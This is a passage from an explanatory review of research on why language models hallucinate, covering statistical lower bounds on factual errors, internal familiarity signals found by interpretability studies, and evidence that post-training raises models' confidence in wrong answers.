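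They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and fabricated less when fewer of the biographies were singletons. When they trained one of the models, T5-Small, on data with a singleton rate of 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced its fabrication rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy at completing particular facts then stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

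However, the timing of the repetition mattered, and it had opposite effects in different model designs. Repetition late in training increased fabrication in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both the start and the end had little or no effect in any of the models.

These experiments support the link between singletons and errors better than they support miscalibration as a remedy. The bound implies that a model trained on many singletons can have a low error rate only if it is miscalibrated, but it doesn't imply that miscalibration reduces errors. A model that becomes certain of the wrong date is also miscalibrated. All the models were also tiny by current standards, and the language models learned the biographies through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

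### How a system can escape the bound

A system that abstains whenever it lacks a fact can avoid these errors entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple example with a database of answers to fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

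Theorem 3 doesn't force the abstaining system to make errors, because the system's δ is large. Suppose a model recalls every birthday in its training data and abstains on all the others, and the missing mass is 20%. Real text would contain answers to that 20% of questions, so the model's output differs from real text by 20 percentage points, and δ is 0.2. This cancels out the singleton rate in the theorem, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to zero.

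Kalai and colleagues say that assistants that do not hallucinate should therefore be "poorly calibrated". Their term δ compares a model's output with real text, while calibration usually means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An assistant can be poorly calibrated in their sense and still have reliable confidence. The abstaining model is always right when it gives a date, so it would be well calibrated in the usual sense if it were certain of those dates. It differs from its training text only in answering less often. Post-training can also damage the usual kind of calibration, but this proof does not require it to.

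When a fact is missing from a database, a search for it returns no match. A neural network has no list of its contents to search, so the existence of an error-free database system does not show that a base model is easy to make error-free.

The bound is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and expect a higher error rate when users ask a different mix of questions. Someone who mostly asks about obscure people will encounter the missing facts more often than the average suggests. But if a person's name or profession gives clues to the answer, the fact is not fully arbitrary, and a model may guess correctly more often than the proof assumes.

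### Why references are a different problem

Theorem 3 does not explain why models fabricate references to books and articles. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears in several places, so Kalai and Vempala expect few references to be singletons. They conclude that nothing statistical forces a pretrained model to invent references, except perhaps to very recent work.

The fabricated references are consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to poor representation, meaning that the model is badly suited to storing or expressing the information even if its training data contained enough examples. Theorem 1 also covers this case. If no setting of a model's parameters would let it separate valid statements from false ones, its misjudgement rate stays high however much text it is trained on.

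"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the *trigram model* as an example of a model that must make errors. This type of language model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences stop at "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after "She" as after "He", and likewise for "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, even if its training text repeats them a million times.

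Modern models can use far more than two words of context, so the trigram example shows only that repetition doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity could cause such errors, because a model's parameters must also store much besides titles. Another possibility is the difficulty in retrieving stored facts that Calderon and colleagues measured. Neither explanation comes with a direct test on references. Both imply that a model could improve by consulting a database of titles while it writes, even one built entirely from its own training text.

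### Broader claims that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no language model can be free of hallucination. They base it on computability, the study of what computers can calculate in principle. They treat a language model as a program that turns each input into an output, and define hallucination as any difference between its output and the correct one.

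The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. It starts with a numbered list of all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number, each model is wrong infinitely often. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every later question.

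The argument is valid, but it has little bearing on birthdays. It shows that for any list of models, there is some possible set of correct answers on which they all fail. A real person's date of birth does not depend on the models' outputs. Looking up a date is also an easy task for a computer, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. The tasks they identify as prone to hallucination are ones like listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet, where the number of strings doubles each time the length increases by one.

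They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their most general theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge. The result is therefore narrower than the title suggests. A model that learns only from examples of inputs and outputs, and has to answer every question, can't be right about every computable problem.

Later papers have repeated the claim in its strong form. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible". Their version of the argument for infinitely many errors appears to contain a mistake. They match question k with a model by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, but that remainder is always k, so each model is matched with only one question. Xu and colleagues' construction does not have this problem.

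Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't memorise an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, which is closer to the problem with obscure people. This limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but it doesn't force the model to answer the rest.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result about infinitely many errors but reject its practical importance, because infinitely many questions can together have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, suppose someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of picking one of them is less than one in a million.

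Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are. This requires enough training examples, all of them correct and drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. They acknowledge that the number needed can be huge. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a limit from computability theory.

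This result is compatible with the singleton bound. Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the same error-free distribution that they use to judge the model. Suzuki and colleagues mistakenly set that work aside as applying only when the training data and the real world have different distributions. If the distribution of questions stays the same while the number of examples grows without limit, the missing mass shrinks towards zero, and so does the minimum error rate. But with any realistic amount of text, a model will still lack many facts about obscure people.

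Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether an abstention counts as an error. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that a model can't guarantee correct answers when it has to generalise to an open-ended world. But it argues that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer, even though it differs from the correct one. If abstentions aren't errors, a model can respond "I don't know" even to the questions in the computability proofs without hallucinating.

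Abstention limits what a model can say. Kalai and colleagues summarise proofs, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, of a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many classes of language, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that gives only birthdays it has read gives up some breadth, because it will never state anyone else's true birthday. The loss is small, since a guess at one of those birthdays would be right only about once in 365.

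## What happens inside a model when a name is unfamiliar

To abstain, a model needs some way to detect that it lacks a fact. Language models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and researchers can make models abstain or guess by strongly changing these signals. But the signals are a much weaker guide to whether the model knows a particular fact, and it is unclear how much models rely on them in ordinary use.

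### How a model answers a factual question

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's *state*, which every layer updates. Each layer includes an *attention* step, which moves information from one token's state to another's. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token.

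Suppose a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* describes three steps that lead to the right answer. In the early layers, the model combines the parts of the name and adds information associated with Obama to their internal states. In the middle layers, attention moves some of that information to the last word, "of", where the model predicts the next word. In the upper layers, the model selects the attribute that fits the sentence, which should be Honolulu.

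The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Each token has its own fixed list of numbers. The model multiplies this list by the final state, number by number, and adds up the results to get the token's score, called a *logit*. It converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable.

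If the model has learned nothing about a name, the first step adds little, but the rest of the sentence still gives city names high logits. A model completing the same sentence about a Brenda Johnston might write "Portland".

### Features for known and unknown names

A state contains many pieces of information, so researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* to separate them. This is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B. That direction is multiplied by a strength, which varies between tokens. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features, so most features have a strength of zero on any given token. Many features correspond to something recognisable.

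In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that reflect whether a model knows an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

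One feature was active mainly on known names of all four types, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active mainly on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

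Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by *steering*, which adds a large multiple of a feature's direction to the model's state. When they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name feature, it abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same method made it decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Without steering, the model abstained when asked about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but steering with the known-name feature made it invent an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

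Turning up the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the attention step that normally retrieve an entity's attributes. This suggests that an unfamiliar name may interrupt recall before the model chooses among possible answers.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed when the chat model abstained. Google had included examples of abstention in the chat model's post-training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training used a familiarity signal that pretraining had already produced, rather than creating a new one.

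### The "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced part of the model with an approximation built from 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a particular prompt.

One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", as a base model might. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

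When the name was unfamiliar, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, which suggests that the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the group further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answered "Basketball".

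To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the active known-entity and known-answer features enough, the model abstained. It abstained without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh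 Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

This would explain why models invent details about entities they have partly learned about. The challenges that GPT-4o invented for the student hacking contest fit this pattern, though nobody has traced that error inside the model.

Some results did not fit. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model abstain on the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

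### Whether models use these features

Steering shows that a feature can change a model's behaviour, but not that the feature normally does. A very large change to an internal state may affect later layers in ways that never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

Che and Li tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), using the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The original method of counting abstentions, which looks for set phrases, would have given 92% for the same replies.

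This steering raised the unknown-name feature to about 118, but the feature never exceeded 31.7 on 400 similar, unedited questions. Che and Li then set the feature to 15.5, a high but normal value, on the last token of the name. Abstention rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they set it to 118 on the same token, abstention rose to 49%.

One test of the known-name feature compared questions that referred to the same entity by a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Over 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole state at the name's last token from the common-name question to the rare-name question raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-name feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The state at that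 token therefore contained the information the model needed, but the feature did not capture it.

The main part of the audit compared matched questions about known and unknown entities. Over 148 pairs, Gemma abstained on 30% of the questions about known entities and 58% of those about unknown ones. Che and Li measured how much of this difference depended on a feature in three ways:

- **Installation** copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question. A score of 1 means that the model then abstains as often as it does for unknown entities.
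- **Removal** copies the value in the other direction. A score of 1 means that the whole difference in abstention disappears.
- **Rescue** starts with a change in an earlier layer that makes an unknown name look more familiar and so reduces abstention. The researchers then restore the feature's original value in a later layer. A score of 1 means that all the lost abstention returns.

| What was changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
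|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Average known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Average known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Singular–plural features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two published features account for little of the difference. Installing the unknown-name feature, for example, raised abstention by 3.4 percentage points out of a possible 27.7. None of the four scores for these features is clearly different from zero. With only 148 pairs, the estimates are imprecise, and the upper ends of their 95% intervals range from 0.24 to 0.39. The features' effects could therefore be larger than estimated, but they are unlikely to account for most of the difference at this point in the model.

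The last row of the table shows that the tests can detect a strong effect. That row covers 147 features that a very small model uses to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are".

Che and Li also tested a broader signal of familiarity, the average difference between a model's states for known and unknown names. In Llama, installing this signal raised abstention on known entities from 30% to 70%, close to the 75% for unknown ones. But removing it from questions about unknown entities only lowered abstention from 75% to 72%, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the signal had a large effect and installing it had a small one. Familiarity seems to influence abstention in both models, but neither seems to depend on a single signal.

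Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a simple classifier could use Gemma 2 2B's internal states from layer 5 onwards to perfectly separate questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. But when the researchers steered the model with the average difference between the two groups, it fabricated more often. A different direction, based on the words that typically open cautious and confident answers, reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%. Finding where a model's internal states differ therefore doesn't establish what controls its answers.

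Che and Li did not test Claude, so their results don't directly contradict the claim that its "can't answer" circuit controls abstention. But most of the evidence for that claim also comes from unusually strong interventions, so the same doubt applies to it.

### Right answers that lose to a rival

A model can give a wrong answer and still have some trace of the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers in the middle layers of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 questions from PopQA and examined the ones where the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top prediction.

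Their main tool was the *logit lens*, which calculates logits from a middle layer's state as if it were the final layer's. They called the right answer decodable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, these would be other people's birthplaces.

The right first token was decodable in 23–42% of the failures, depending on the model. Some of these cases are luck, since a random guess among nine options is right 11% of the time. A control decoder trained on random answers found the right token in 10–15% of failures, compared with 27–31% for one trained on correct answers. The three real decoding methods often disagreed about which failures were decodable, and all three agreed on only 10–16% of them. There is good evidence that some failures are decodable, but it is hard to say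 which ones.

In these cases, the right token has a lower logit than its strongest rival at the end of the network. Common words often start with an advantage. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average final state across all questions favoured the wrong token over the right one. But removing the part of the state linked to word frequency corrected the first token in only 2–5% of failures, so this advantage was not the main obstacle.

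Ruscio and Thompson then directly raised the right first token's support in the final state to the typical level for the model's correct answers. That token became the model's top choice in 83–92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. But the full answer was right in only 30–38% of failures. A correct first token can still lead to a wrong answer, just as "San" can begin San Francisco, San Diego or San Antonio.

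These results don't show that the models knew most of the answers. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the change, and a strong enough change can make almost any token the model's top choice. Among failures with similar gaps between the right token and the competing token, the change also worked less often in all eight models when the right token had been decodable.

Changing the format of a question gives better evidence that a model has stored a fact. For 18–45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one format that produced the right answer and another that did not. They copied the model's internal state about three-quarters of the way through the network from the successful version into the failed one. This corrected the first token of the answer in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The failed version therefore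 lacked specific information about the fact before the last layers, even though the model could produce it from another prompt. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored.

### Recall and truth

A model can also recall something real about a subject and still give a false answer. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because he is closely associated with the city. Internally, this error may look much like a correct answer, because in both cases the model draws on what it has learned about Obama.

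*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested this idea on 12,293 questions. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the subject. They classed the other errors as unassociated.

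Unassociated errors, in which the model did not rely heavily on the subject's name, made up 94% of all Llama 3 8B's answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular. Given the model's accuracy, that is about 99% and 71% of the wrong answers, respectively. False associations were much more common for the most popular subjects, but most errors about them were still unassociated.

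The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers, so an "unassociated" error may still depend partly on the name. But other measurements support the distinction. In the middle layers, the states for names were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated errors. The model also spread its probability over more possible answers when it made an unassociated error.

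Unassociated errors are easier to detect than associated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier using the last token's state scored 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors. The researchers conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

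This also limits what a model can learn from examples of abstention. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to abstain on questions that had produced unassociated errors, it abstained on 82% of new questions of that kind. But it abstained on only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, and on 30% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Even when fine-tuned directly on associated errors, it abstained on only 33% of new ones.

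### What a model can detect about its own knowledge

The best-supported conclusion is that models can distinguish well-known names from invented ones before they begin to answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four small Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Simple measures of the concentration of a model's internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with scores of 0.95–1.00, and famous names from real but obscure ones about equally well.

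Recognising a name did not guarantee a correct answer. Brzezinka asked each model about 42 famous athletes, five times each, and counted the athletes it described correctly every time. The count was 0 for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. A more lenient standard, which allowed harmless omissions and answers that were cut short, raised these counts to 6 and 33. So the smallest model could recognise famous athletes almost perfectly and still make false claims about most of them.

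A clear signal that a name was unfamiliar did not make these models abstain either. They declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people.

A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), found that only one of twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, abstained without intervention. Steering this model away from familiarity raised abstention on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it towards familiarity reduced abstention on unknown names from 73% to zero. A model can therefore have a familiarity signal without acting on it. The experiment does not show how much Gemma-4 relies on the signal in normal use, for the reasons Che and Li give.

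The follow-up study also found that the signal may be too coarse to reflect how obscure a real entity is. In models trained extensively on Polish text, the signal rose with page views on Polish Wikipedia, with average correlations of 0.28–0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11. Those models could still separate real Polish names from invented ones, but their signal was almost as strong for obscure people as for famous ones.

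Signals about particular facts are weaker. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model that responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones, but its score for distinguishing them was only 0.73. A model's own statements about what it knows are unreliable. When the same researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various entities, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

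This matters most for details that are much rarer than the names they belong to, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. A model trained on his papers may recognise his name well enough to answer, without a reliable signal that it hasn't learned the date.

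## How post-training raises confidence in wrong answers

A base model's token probabilities are often a fair guide to whether its answers are right, but post-training can make them much less reliable. The best-known early evidence is from 2023, when OpenAI published charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards a model for better replies. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts in the 2025 version of their paper.

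GPT-4 is now an old model. The test was also multiple choice, with four options, so the model could not make up an answer as it could if asked for someone's birthday. Researchers have since proposed three main reasons why post-training might cause overconfidence: developers train models on facts the models do not know, raters mark down replies that express doubt, and a common training objective keeps rewarding a wider gap between preferred and rejected replies.

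### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers from people or other models. Some of these answers contain facts that the base model never learned. If an example gives an obscure person's birthday, the model can memorise that date, or it can learn to respond to unfamiliar names with some date.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples on PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked the base model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions.

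The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and it answered other questions less accurately. The drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts it had learned. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts that the base model had always got right was 96% at the best stopping point, but 56% after 50 passes.

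*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer Qwen and Llama models. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy on known facts outside the training data reached 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall when all the training facts were known.

Kaplan and colleagues trace most of the forgetting to interference between similar names. When they taught a model the locations of invented cities with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. Penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions also reduced the forgetting from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

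The model may still store the facts it appears to have lost. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on unknown facts, then recovered some of the lost accuracy by changing the strength of a single internal feature. Between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts were ones the same model could answer after fine-tuning on known facts. Fine-tuning may also cause errors by making newly learned answers more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that found this effect.

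These experiments concern mistakes about facts the model once knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied facts it had never learned. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways:

- When every example gave the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
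- When unfamiliar examples had the answer "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar questions.
- When the same number of "I don't know" answers appeared on random examples, the model's abstentions did not depend on how familiar a question was.

When a question was unfamiliar, the model gave the kind of response it had been trained to give to other unfamiliar questions. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the reward for abstaining determined whether the model guessed.

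But a model can guess without being overconfident. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. On unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned model's probabilities also approached an even split, as they should when a model doesn't know the answer. Training on unfamiliar facts can explain why an assistant names a date at all, but it explains less well why it gives that date a probability of 95%.

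In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried removing facts the model did not know from ordinary training data. For each factual claim in 3,468 example answers, a second model wrote five questions, and the base version of Qwen3-4B answered each question twice. The researchers removed the claims that the base model could not recall consistently, about a fifth of the total.

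They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The model trained on the original answers declined 4 of these requests, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims. The model trained on the edited answers declined 252, and Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, but it made about half as many supported claims (2,561, compared with 5,061). Removing unknown facts may not fully explain the improvement. When too little of an answer remained after editing, the researchers' method could replace it with a refusal, which would teach the model directly to abstain.

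### Raters who mark down doubt

Developers often ask people to choose the better of two replies, then train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike phrases such as "I think it's", the assistant will learn to leave them out.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined several sets of human preferences used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.5% of the preferred replies and 5.0% of the rejected ones. Expressions of strong certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected replies, and raters favoured plain statements most. The reward model's scores followed the same order, averaging 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

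The difference in the human ratings is small, and it may not reflect a dislike of doubt, because people and models may express doubt more often when their answers are worse. Later tests avoid this problem by adding doubt to otherwise identical answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a good reward model should prefer a wrong answer stated hesitantly to the same answer stated directly, but all the reward models it tested preferred the direct version. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer expressed doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models scored the same reply higher when it came with a higher numerical confidence rating, whether the reply was good or bad.

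An assistant can mislead people without claiming certainty. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people in the United States saw the beginnings of answers to questions about obscure capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plainly stated answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with an expression of doubt.

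These studies concern the wording of replies. An assistant could learn to drop "I think" and still have well-calibrated token probabilities, so raters' preferences about wording do not fully explain why those probabilities become less reliable.

### An objective that always rewards a wider gap

*The Alignment Paradox* argues that the training objective itself pushes token probabilities towards extremes. Its main example is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For each pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

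loss = −ln σ(β × gap)

gap = ln(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − ln(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))

P is the probability the model gives a whole reply, and P₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is a constant, here 0.1. The gap starts at zero because the two copies are identical. Training widens it by making the chosen reply more probable, the rejected reply less probable, or both.

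| Gap | Loss | Rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

The benefit of widening the gap shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the objective has no stopping point. *The Alignment Paradox* presents a proof that this drives the model towards complete certainty when a training pair concerns a fact the original model lacked.

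The loss does behave this way, but that alone doesn't establish the proof's conclusion. If the rejected reply gave someone's birthday as 3 July, the model could widen the gap by making 3 July much less probable while still spreading its probability over the other dates. The gap also concerns replies to training prompts, so the formula doesn't determine how confident the model will be about other questions.

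The pressure to widen the gap without limit also depends on each pair having a consistent winner. If raters preferred one reply 70% of the time and the training data reflected that split, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 8.5 and would rise if the gap widened further. Pretraining has a similar limit, because in real text the same words are followed by different continuations. A typical preference dataset has no such limit, because it contains only one judgement per pair. DPO could therefore make a model overconfident, but only experiments can show by how much.

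### Confident errors in five pairs of models

The same paper compares five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their developers' post-trained versions. Each model answered 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The researchers counted *confident errors*, which are wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. A three-token answer at this threshold has an overall probability of about 86%.

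The last two columns of the table show how many answers at or above the threshold were right, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 97% | 74% |
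| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 96% | 77% |

The base version of Mistral-7B gave 2,378 right answers and 97 wrong ones above the threshold, so 96% were right, about as many as their probabilities implied. The post-trained version gave 4,133 right and 1,366 wrong, so only 75% were right. Confident wrong answers rose 14-fold because the post-trained version gave about 2.2 times as many confident answers, and each was about 6.3 times as likely to be wrong.

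The multiples are large partly because the base models made so few confident errors. After post-training, confident errors still made up only 2.5–9.3% of all answers, but they are the errors that a check based on token probability is most likely to miss. They were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were clearly false.

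The paper also follows one model through post-training. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, published a version from each stage. The last stage uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right | Top token's lead at the start of the answer |
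|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 96% | 1.26 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 92% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 621 | 88% | 1.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 87% | 2.02 |

The lead is the difference in logits between the most probable token and the second most probable. It grew at every stage of post-training. Longer answers don't explain the change, because all the versions gave answers of about three tokens. DPO added the largest number of confident errors, but supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled them, so DPO's objective, which keeps widening the gap between two replies, cannot be the only cause.

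A second sequence, based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned version replied in longer sentences, whose ordinary words lowered the average token probability. With a threshold of 0.80, confident errors rose slightly after fine-tuning, from 1,341 to 1,473.

### Late layers and repeated answers

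The researchers applied the logit lens to successive layers to find out where the confidence arises. In Mistral-7B's confident answers, the top token's logit lead over the second most likely token stayed close to zero through most of the 32 layers, then grew to more than 4 in the last few. A lead of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the second.

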